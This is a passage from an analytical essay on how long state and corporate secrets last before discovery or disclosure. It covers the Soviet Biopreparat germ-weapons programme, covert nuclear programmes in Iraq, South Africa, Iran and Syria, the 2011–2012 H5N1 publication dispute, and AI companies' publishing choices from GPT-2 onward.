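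Biopreparat eventually ran some 40 institutes and factories. Kanatjan Alibekov, its deputy director, who later took the name Ken Alibek, put its staff at around 30,000. Biopreparat used two cover stories. It told outsiders that its institutes did civilian work, which was true of about 15 per cent of the work. It told many employees that the secret part was defence against germ weapons. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive, and at one virus institute just 30 of 4,200 staff had that clearance. Igor Domaradsky, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought the other employees must have guessed.

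This large organisation kept its secret longer than we would expect from Pozen's argument that secrets leak as more people learn them. Most of the staff knew only part of it, they could not easily leave the country, and each institute had two KGB departments that controlled its documents and communications. The factories were also easier to explain than a uranium plant, because the same equipment can make vaccines.

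### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax, normally a disease of livestock, killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology institute in the city.

The institute belonged to the defence ministry and was not part of Biopreparat. Workers there had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The official Soviet count was 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses reported about 105 deaths, and one article gave a figure as high as a thousand. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so nobody can establish the true number.

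The United States raised the matter publicly in March 1980. On 24 March the Soviet news agency TASS replied with an article, "A Germ of Lying", which blamed tainted meat and accused Washington of stirring up the arms race. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, reports that American analysts quickly rejected this explanation. It was harder to dismiss outside the government, because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and people can catch it from meat.

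Soviet officials kept to their account of the 1979 anthrax outbreak for years. On 11 April 1988 they presented it at a public meeting at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington, with more meetings to follow at American universities. Two days later David Einsel, an army general on the National Intelligence Council, sent the CIA's deputy director a memo about the meetings, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had followed the case from the start, leaned towards the Soviet account at the time.

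Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In May 1992, as president of Russia, he said in an interview that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". Russian generals still expressed doubt that the military institute was responsible.

Meselson settled the question with a team of American and Russian scientists working in the city. Local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, and relatives of the dead could say where each victim had lived and worked. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped these homes and workplaces in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone that ran south from the military institute to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the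 outbreak. Bad meat would have harmed people wherever shops sold it, regardless of the wind. The Moscow Times reported in *Anthrax probe points to military lab* that the team had also identified the day of the release.

The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union about 11 months after the outbreak. The admission came after 13 years, and the published proof after more than 15. The decisive evidence had existed since 1979 in hospitals and in families' memories, but nobody could collect it until the Soviet Union collapsed.

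### Two defectors and an admission

The accident pointed to one military institute but revealed little about Biopreparat. That secret came out when Pasechnik defected to Britain. Zilinskas dates the defection to March 1989, but most accounts give October. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik told British and American intelligence that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than they had estimated.

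Britain and the United States kept this from the public. In May 1990 they protested to Moscow in private, because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was negotiating other arms agreements with them. Gorbachev replied that he would find out, and later said there was no such programme, although a senior party official had sent him a memo describing it.

Secrecy within the Soviet government made it easier to mislead foreigners. Only about four people in the leadership reportedly knew everything, and the foreign ministry had to rely on answers written by the military and Biopreparat. Alibek delivered the draft reply to the May 1990 protest to a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov. According to Alibek, Karpov said he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and that nothing in the reply was true.

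British and American experts first visited some of the sites in 1991, but their hosts still lied to them about the work done there. In April 1992 Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive programme. That September Russia signed a statement with Britain and the United States admitting that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Alibek defected that autumn. Chas (2022) credits the two defectors with revealing the full extent of the programme.

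The rival lag was about 16 years and the public lag about 19, counted from the founding of Biopreparat. Zilinskas reports that all official documents from the time remain classified, so the technical lag has not ended. Under Vladimir Putin, senior Russian officials have gone back to saying the programme was purely defensive. The programme's most important facilities remain closed to outsiders, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

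### How Iraq hid its calutrons

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, all but five member states promise never to make nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they keep the promise. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that each state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material to check that none is missing.

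The original system covered only the sites a state chose to declare. Many experts think the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find any undeclared sites. According to Baker, Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities under this system without the IAEA noticing.

Iraq's nuclear programme grew after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981. From about 1982 Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium. One of its main methods used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the Americans had built at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient. The Smyth Report had described the method in 1945. Foreign analysts knew that Iraq wanted a bomb and was trying to buy equipment, but they were watching for more modern methods and missed the calutrons.

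Iraq's secret calutron programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far more power than they normally have, and an Iraqi defector described the programme to the Americans. In late June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the calutrons away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in early July, about nine years after it began. Iraq had also planned to take uranium from a reactor under IAEA inspection, but wartime bombing had happened to destroy other equipment that the plan needed.

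This failure led governments to negotiate the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and look for traces of nuclear material.

### South Africa, Iran and Syria

South Africa joined the NPT only in July 1991, so it did not violate the treaty by building its bombs. Its prime minister approved the programme in 1974. In the summer of 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, whose own satellites confirmed the find, and the news was public by August. South Africa abandoned the planned test there under international pressure, but later built six bombs. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that his country had built and dismantled them. Foreign governments and newspaper readers knew of a probable programme within about three years of its approval,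 but confirmation took 19 years.

Iran began secret work on centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, in 1985. Around 2000 it started building a large underground centrifuge plant near Natanz. An Iranian opposition group announced the site in August 2002 and is usually credited with finding it, but Baker is more persuaded by analysts who argue that American intelligence had told the IAEA first. Public disclosure came about two years after construction began and 17 years after the centrifuge work began.

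Iran's second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow near Qom, was much smaller. Iran said it had begun building in 2007, but Western governments thought the work had started earlier. On 21 September 2009 Iran wrote to the IAEA about the plant, reportedly after learning that Western intelligence already knew. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence publicly. American officials said they had been following it for several years, which suggests that they kept quiet until they had a stronger case or Iran forced them to speak.

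Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert around 2001, with North Korean help, and disguised it as an ordinary building. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite photographs but didn't know what it was. In the spring of 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside that showed parts of a reactor. Israeli aircraft destroyed it that September, and the US government published the evidence in April 2008.

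Western agencies told the IAEA about the site only after the bombing. The IAEA then checked Syria's explanations. Syria had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can shield people from radiation, and said it was for hospital treatment rooms. But the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries once the building was gone. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

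| Programme | Counted from | How rivals found it | Rival lag | Public lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Founding, 1973 | Defector, 1989 | 16 years | 19 years |
| Iraq's secret enrichment | About 1982 | Defector and inspectors, 1991 | 9 years | 9 years |
| South Africa's bombs | Approval, 1974 | Soviet satellite, 1977 | 3 years | 3 years (suspected), 19 (confirmed) |
| Iran, Natanz | Construction, about 2000 | Probably American intelligence, by 2002 | 2 years at most | 2 years |
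| Iran, Fordow | Construction, 2006 or 2007 | Western intelligence, before September 2009 | under 3 years | 2 to 3 years |
| Syria's reactor | Construction, about 2001 | Photographs from inside, 2007 | 6 years | 7 years |

The lags for Iran look short partly because they are measured from the construction of a large plant. Foreign intelligence has been much better at finding big buildings than at finding the research that comes before them. The Syrian building was also big, but satellites could see only its outer walls.

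### The opposite error in 2003

In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. They invaded in March 2003. Investigators then searched for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, led an official inquiry into British intelligence on Iraqi weapons. It reported in July 2004 that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had relied on very few human sources, some of whom were passing on what others had told them. After the war MI6 came to doubt a large part of this reporting and withdrew some of it. The inquiry also thought that the government's published dossier on the weapons had left out warnings about how thin the evidence was.

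Butler's inquiry partly blamed the later overestimate of Iraq's weapons on the failure of 1991. Analysts had underestimated Iraq once and did not want to do so again, so they tended to assume the worst case. Iraq's record of deception had the same effect, because when inspectors found nothing, analysts could take it as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons better.

Defectors exposed Biopreparat and the calutrons, but a defector was also the source of one of the worst intelligence errors of 2003. An Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had germ laboratories on trucks, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made this up. Nobody had properly checked the role he claimed to have held. There was better support for Pasechnik's account, since he had directed an institute, Alibek later confirmed much of what he said, and foreign experts could visit some of the sites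 he had described.

### Counting the cases

Historians and political scientists have compiled several records of nuclear programmes, but most do not measure how long detection took. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach listed plants since 1939 that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and marked which were covert. To calculate detection times, a researcher would still need to find out when foreign intelligence learned of each covert plant. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount compared American estimates of foreign programmes with what later became known, and found both overestimates and underestimates. Jeffrey Richelson's *Spying on the Bomb* (2006) is a narrative history of American nuclear intelligence that draws on declassified documents and interviews.

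Baker uses Philipp Bleek's list of when states pursued nuclear weapons. Seven states did so as NPT members, despite having promised not to: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None is known to have acquired a weapon while still a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use a narrower count, limited to secret programmes that went beyond basic research and came to light after 1990. The four they find are Iraq's calutrons, Iran's undeclared plants, Syria's reactor and North Korea's restarted programme. That is a little over one discovery every nine years between 1991 and 2024. The rate falls by half without Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began before 1991.

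The date of discovery also depends on how much knowledge counts as discovery. The Americans had seen Syria's building before they identified it, and they had suspected Iraq long before they heard of the calutrons. These dates usually come from officials, who may want to appear well informed or to protect a source.

### Why few nuclear programmes may have stayed hidden

Baker, who studied nuclear inspections for lessons about AI treaties, accepts that the public would not know about a nuclear weapons programme kept perfectly secret, but gives two reasons to think there have been few. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, and a weapon provides neither if nobody knows about it. New leaders or changed circumstances can also lead a state to reveal an old programme, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

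Deterrence gives a state a reason to reveal a finished bomb, but an unfinished programme deters nobody and invites attack, as it did in Syria's case. Baker notes that Israel and South Africa did not hurry to announce their weapons. A change of leadership can take decades, so his second reason suggests that secrets come out eventually, but not that they come out soon. Neither reason would have led the Soviet Union to announce its germ weapons, since it had signed a treaty banning them and had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies.

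The physical evidence is a stronger reason to expect discovery. Making weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, the step the Nth Country Experiment left out, takes special equipment, much of which states have to buy abroad. Both materials are radioactive, so even traces wiped from a surface can reveal them. Designing and assembling the weapon leaves far fewer traces.

Inspectors have also depended heavily on intelligence agencies. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA had investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers from the Security Council. He found no case in which the agency had found a secret plant through its ordinary procedures.

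The Additional Protocol has helped, but few states have tested it. Iran is the only state known to have pursued weapons while the protocol applied to it. The IAEA discovered that Iran had done undeclared work, but not exactly what that work was. Even for states that nobody suspects, the agency is slow to rule out secret activity. In 2021 it had still not finished evaluating 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force.

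### A model of concealment overtaking detection

Allison and Herzog argue that secret programmes may become harder to find because 3D printing, better simulation software and especially AI could reduce the need for large sites, foreign suppliers and experienced staff. Businesses improve these tools continuously for their own reasons, while detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis, as when the discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol.

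They give concealment a score *P* and detection a score *D*, and call the difference, *A* = *P* − *D*, the relative advantage of the state that is hiding something. *P* starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. *D* starts at 50 and gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. The chance of detecting a secret programme is then

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e<sup>0.4*A*</sup>).

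The chance of detection can never fall below 10 per cent. (The article also prints a simpler version of the formula with a sign reversed, so that detection would improve as concealment did.) The chance rises very steeply, from 12 per cent when concealment is 10 points ahead to 55 per cent when the two are level and 98 per cent when detection is 10 points ahead. The result therefore depends mostly on how soon *P* overtakes *D*, which takes a little over six years in the slowest scenario.

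In the model, states start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. The expected number of undetected programmes, *R*, is this rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, added up over ten years. The probability of at least one is 1 − e<sup>−*R*</sup>. In some versions, more states start programmes once concealment is far ahead of detection, and the rate can rise to four times its normal level.

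| How fast concealment improves | Usual detection, steady rate of attempts | Usual detection, more attempts when hiding is easy | Large early upgrades to detection, more attempts when hiding is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 36 months | 16% | 16% | about 0% |
| Doubles every 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

Each percentage is the chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years. The upgrades add 12, 10 and 10 points to *D* in years one, three and six, and also make detection more reliable at a given lead. The upgrades almost remove the risk if concealment improves slowly. If concealment doubles every seven months, they come too late to make much difference, and Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would do better to restrict the tools or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

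Allison and Herzog present the model as a way of organising the argument, not as a forecast, which is wise because most of the numbers are guesses. The starting values are hard to reconcile with the record. With *D* 30 points ahead, the formula makes detection practically certain today. They support their choice with the IAEA's goal of a 90 per cent chance of noticing a significant diversion of material. But as Baker explains, that goal applies to material at declared sites, and the agency has no comparable process for finding secret ones. Iraq's calutrons and Syria's reactor went unidentified for years.

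The rate of attempts has a similar weakness, because Allison and Herzog check it against the programmes that came to light. Any that stayed hidden would make the true rate higher. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But by their formula it would cut *R* by only about 6 per cent, because the chance of escape when concealment is far ahead of detection would fall from 90 to 85 per cent.

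The model's main limitation for studying how long secrecy lasts is that each programme in it either escapes detection or does not. Real programmes mostly came to light after some years, and the delay mattered a great deal. Israel identified the Syrian reactor before it started running, while Iraq might have had a bomb within a few years if its 1990 invasion of Kuwait had not led to the war that exposed its programme.

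## Publish or withhold: the bird-flu papers and AI research

Biopreparat's scientists worked for a state that could forbid them to publish, but most researchers who study dangerous viruses in the United States and Europe work at universities or hospitals and expect to publish what they find. In late 2011 the US government asked two groups of these researchers to leave the details out of their papers on bird flu, but it changed its mind four months later. AI companies have faced a similar decision about what to publish since 2019, and now withhold much more than they did then.

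### The American default since 1985

President Reagan set the default rule for American science in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. These results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the work, and it should decide this before it awards the grant.

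The directive acknowledges that Soviet bloc intelligence was targeting American universities and federal laboratories. But the National Academy of Sciences had concluded in 1982 that open scientific communication contributed little to the technology the Soviet Union was acquiring. The directive also treats scientific leadership as part of national security, and says that this leadership requires the free exchange of ideas. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 article in *Physics Today*, says researchers had fought hard for the policy and dates the debate from a 1976 report by Pentagon advisers.

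*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was less enthusiastic and warned of a loophole. The directive allows other restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", including export-control laws, which a National Security Agency employee invoked against academic cryptographers in 1977.

NSDD-189 gives officials few options between classifying research and leaving it unrestricted. It also hardly applies to AI companies, because they fund most of their own research and the directive excludes proprietary work.

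### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, of which 340 were fatal. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes a dispute over whether that death rate exaggerates the danger, since people with mild infections may never be tested.

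Separate groups led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin reported altering H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. The results suggested that the virus might be able to start a human pandemic, which some experts had doubted because it had not done so in 15 years.

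Fouchier presented his findings at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. People therefore knew the result existed before the government's advisers had decided what to do about the papers, and only the papers' contents could still be withheld.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, reviewed both papers that autumn. In 2005 it had decided not to recommend withholding details of how researchers had re-created the 1918 flu virus. This time its members agreed that the journals should print the main conclusion but omit details that would let someone repeat the work. The government passed this on to *Science* and *Nature* as a non-binding request and announced it on 20 December, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), published by CIDRAP,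 a research centre at the University of Minnesota.

Paul Keim, the board's chairman, accepted that the details would get out eventually, as those of nuclear bombs had, but he hoped a delay would give work on vaccines and drugs a head start. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board also feared full publication would encourage more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accident more likely.

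Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his response would depend on whether the government produced a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. The government had no working system for doing so. Alberts was still more willing to cooperate than Joliot-Curie, who had refused Szilard's request in 1939 partly because he doubted that other laboratories would keep to a pact.

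In January 2012 the two lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes this as a 60-day pause that they later extended. It ended on 23 January 2013, according to *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (CIDRAP, 2013). The pause applied to new experiments and did not stop the researchers from publishing finished ones.

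### Why the board reversed itself

The authors presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 and then revised their papers. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the arguments on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority read Fouchier's data as suggesting that his altered viruses were as harmful as the original strain, and thought his paper would directly enable misuse. The disagreement was therefore more about what Fouchier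 had made than about how to weigh openness against safety.

The two sides also differed on the benefits. The majority expected knowledge of the mutations to help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and people and decide which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that the surveillance system was too slow to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. They added that natural strains might evolve in other ways, in which case looking for the published mutations could distract officials from more important ones.

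A third argument for release was diplomatic. Pandemic preparation depends on countries sharing information, and some members feared that other governments would see the United States as withholding findings that could protect their people.

Outsiders cannot fully check the board's reasoning, because the board also considered unpublished epidemiological data and a classified briefing. But the case for release was stronger in March than in December, since the authors had clarified their results and the government still had no system for sharing the details with selected scientists. Both sides on the board called for such a system. Without one, redaction would have kept the information from public health researchers as well as potential attackers.

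*The Scientist* reported that the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, and the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Francis Collins, accepted the recommendation on 20 April. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The technical lag for Fouchier's work was about nine months, counted from his talk in Malta. Nobody is known to have misused either paper, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because a secret weapons programme would hide any misuse.

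### From controlling papers to controlling grants

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity concluded that the search for risks should not start with a finished manuscript, and American policy moved towards reviewing experiments before they began. In February 2013 the health department listed seven conditions for funding work that would make H5N1 transmissible between mammals through the air. Two of them were that the virus could evolve naturally and that the researchers expected to share their information broadly, so the government would now fund such work only if it was fit to publish.

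In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The health department replaced the pause with a review process in December 2017, and the White House issued a broader policy in May 2024. Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for dropping the condition about natural evolution, which had kept researchers from creating a pandemic virus that would probably never have existed otherwise.

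On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced these rules with a *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The policy defines this as work that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible. An independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

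The policy covers publication in much less detail. It suggests that journals "could consider" stricter review for manuscripts on borderline work, and it directs institutions not to release information that would compromise national security. It does not ban purely computational research unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved. It also does not ban privately funded work, though institutions that receive federal money must report it.

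In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist and longtime critic of such experiments, reads the ban as covering work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. That seems right, since both groups set out to achieve one of the listed outcomes. If so, the government would no longer have to decide whether to publish such a paper, because it would not have paid for the work. A foreign or private laboratory could still do the experiment and submit the results to a journal.

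Some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the new U.S. rules are worded too vaguely, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still had the policy on its watchlist in November 2026. Until it set its own requirements, NIH was keeping on hold the projects it had already identified.

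### When publication helps the defender

Publishing a discovery can help both people who want to misuse it and people who want to prevent misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask which group gains more. This depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and how well each side can understand and apply it. It also depends on how much effort defenders can put into finding a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere.

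On these measures, it is usually better to disclose software flaws. A criminal may find a flaw independently, so silence offers limited protection. Once the software's maker knows about the flaw, it can often write a complete fix and send it to millions of computers within days. Many AI researchers had borrowed their views on openness from computer security, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the comparison can mislead. If someone uses AI to write convincing lies, for example, no software update can stop people from believing them.

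The case for publishing the bird-flu papers looks weaker, by the same measures, than the case for disclosing a software flaw. A vaccine takes months to make and longer to distribute, and the minority on the NSABB doubted that the surveillance system could use the data. The strongest reason for release was the majority's judgement that the papers would not help an attacker much. If the board had accepted the minority's reading of Fouchier's results, the theory would have been a reason to withhold them.

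In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how publishing could affect competition between AI developers. He thought that more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, because more people could use the technology. He was concerned about a later period, when companies or states might be close to building very advanced AI and openness could make it harder for the leader to take safety precautions. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and a precaution would delay it by four. It can take the precaution and still finish first. If its rivals learn enough from its publications to cut the lead to three months, taking the precaution would put it behind.

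Bostrom therefore distinguished between kinds of openness. Sharing code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could tighten the race. Sharing safety methods and being open about goals seemed good in both the short and the long term. He also acknowledged the argument that secrecy could let a small group monopolise a very powerful technology.

The argument depends on the leader using the extra time for safety. A company could just as easily use a six-month lead to build a stronger model or sell more of the current one. Secrecy can also intensify a race if rivals overestimate how far ahead the leader is, as the American fear of a German atomic bomb showed.

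### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI warned in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people could use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company published a paper on the design and released a much smaller version, but withheld the full model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run the model.

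OpenAI then published larger versions in May and August, while outside researchers studied the risks. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but did not think this was accurate enough to rely on alone.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, had already published their own version of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Withholding GPT-2's weights kept a comparable model from the public for only about six months, because the paper had explained the design and the computing was affordable. In Shevlane and Dafoe's later terms, a capable attacker would soon have had the knowledge anyway. The delay did give researchers time to test detectors, the kind of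 head start Keim had wanted for vaccines.

OpenAI disclosed less about each of its next two major models. In 2020 it described GPT-3's size and training in a paper but withheld the weights, and customers used the model through OpenAI's servers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives test results and discusses risks, but omits the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

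In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design on which all the GPT models rely. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had made it harder for researchers to publish. According to current and former staff, "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

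Other companies kept releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model with a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. Alibaba and Moonshot AI, also Chinese, released strong open-weight models too, and such releases continued in 2026. A company that is behind has less to lose by publishing and can gain users, reputation and free improvements from outsiders. This may explain why the leading American companies became more secretive while many of their challengers did not.

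Releasing weights is harder to undo than publishing a paper or selling access. A company can add a safeguard or block a user when it runs a model on its own servers, but it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Open weights still do not reveal everything, because few companies publish their training data, and someone who can run a model may not be able to build the next one.

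In October 2026 OpenAI did nearly the opposite of what it had done in 2019. It published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. The manuscripts therefore show rivals what the model can do without showing how OpenAI built it, much as the Pentagon's 1980 announcement confirmed that stealth worked.

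### Telling safety, commerce and national security apart

Companies and governments withhold research to prevent harm, to protect their business or to keep an advantage over foreign states. They often have more than one of these reasons, and a company has an obvious motive to describe a commercial secret as a safety measure. Their actions are therefore usually better evidence of their reasons than their public statements are.

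| | Safety | Commerce | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays secret | Details that would help someone cause harm | Anything a rival could copy or use against the company | Anything that would help a hostile state |
| Who can still see it | Vetted researchers, including foreigners and competitors | Staff and business partners | People with clearance or from approved countries |
| When the secrecy ends | Once defences exist or the risk proves small | Once a rival catches up or the advantage is gone | When a government decides |

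The NSABB's request of December 2011 fits well under safety. The board wanted the papers to omit only the details needed to repeat the work, and wanted those details given to scientists in any country who had a legitimate need for them. The Dutch demand for an export licence belongs more under national security, because it concerned sending the information abroad.

Withholding GPT-2 also looks mostly like a safety decision. OpenAI shared the model with outside researchers, released it in stages and published the full version after finding little misuse. Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity, and the decision did attract it, but a company protecting a product would not have given the model away nine months later.

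GPT-4 is harder to classify. Details of the model's size and hardware would help a competitor plan its spending but would be of little use to a fraudster. Bostrom's argument, though, gives a safety reason to hide even these facts, because they could speed up a race, so the same secret can serve both commercial and safety purposes. A better test is whether the company publishes what Bostrom thought safe to share, such as safety methods, and whether it publishes findings that embarrass it.

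Google DeepMind did poorly on that second test, if the Financial Times was right. The newspaper's sources said the company had stopped research that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with rivals. Hiding such a weakness protects sales but does not prevent misuse. The report also included a claim that DeepMind had blocked a paper about a flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT, but a person close to the company denied that it suppressed such work. Delaying the paper to let OpenAI fix the flaw would have been a normal safety precaution, but refusing to publish it at all would not.

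National security has so far played a smaller part in what AI companies publish. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted models whose weights were already public. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### How far open-weight models trail

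The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure how long closed models keep their lead. It combines many tests into a single score, notes when a closed model first reaches a given score, and counts the months until an open-weight model does the same.

In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), Epoch put the gap between open and closed models at about a year. In October 2025 it estimated an average of about three months, using its newer combined score. A third estimate, *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026), compares countries, but it is relevant because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. That lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. The choice of tests and models clearly affects the estimate, and developers can train a model to do well on popular tests. A reasonable summary is a lag of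 between three months and a year over the period Epoch studied.

These figures measure how quickly a capability spreads and are weak evidence of how quickly secrets leak. The developers of an open-weight model may have read published papers, made the same discoveries independently, hired people from a rival or bought more computing power. Some may have trained their model on a closed model's answers. This technique, called distillation, copies some of the closed model's behaviour without revealing how it was built. A company can also shorten the gap by releasing the weights of one of its models, as OpenAI did in August 2025.

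Outsiders can match a technology while its developer still keeps the technical details secret. In July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 3.1, whose largest version performed about as well as the original GPT-4. But by October 2026, more than three and a half years after GPT-4's release, OpenAI had still not published the model's size or training method. Similarly, outsiders had public-key cryptography long before the British government published its papers on it.

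Epoch also measures the gap from the day a company releases a closed model, so its figures leave out the time between training and release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. With those months included, OpenAI was about 23 months ahead of the public release of Llama 3.1.

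## AI companies: leaks, theft and models not yet announced

An AI company can use a new model for its own work before outsiders know the model exists, a practice known as internal deployment. The company then has to keep the model's existence secret, as well as the training methods and weights it already withholds. In the 2026 cases with known dates, models' existence stayed secret for weeks rather than years. Some break-ins and accidents at the same companies stayed hidden for longer.

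### From internal use to announcement

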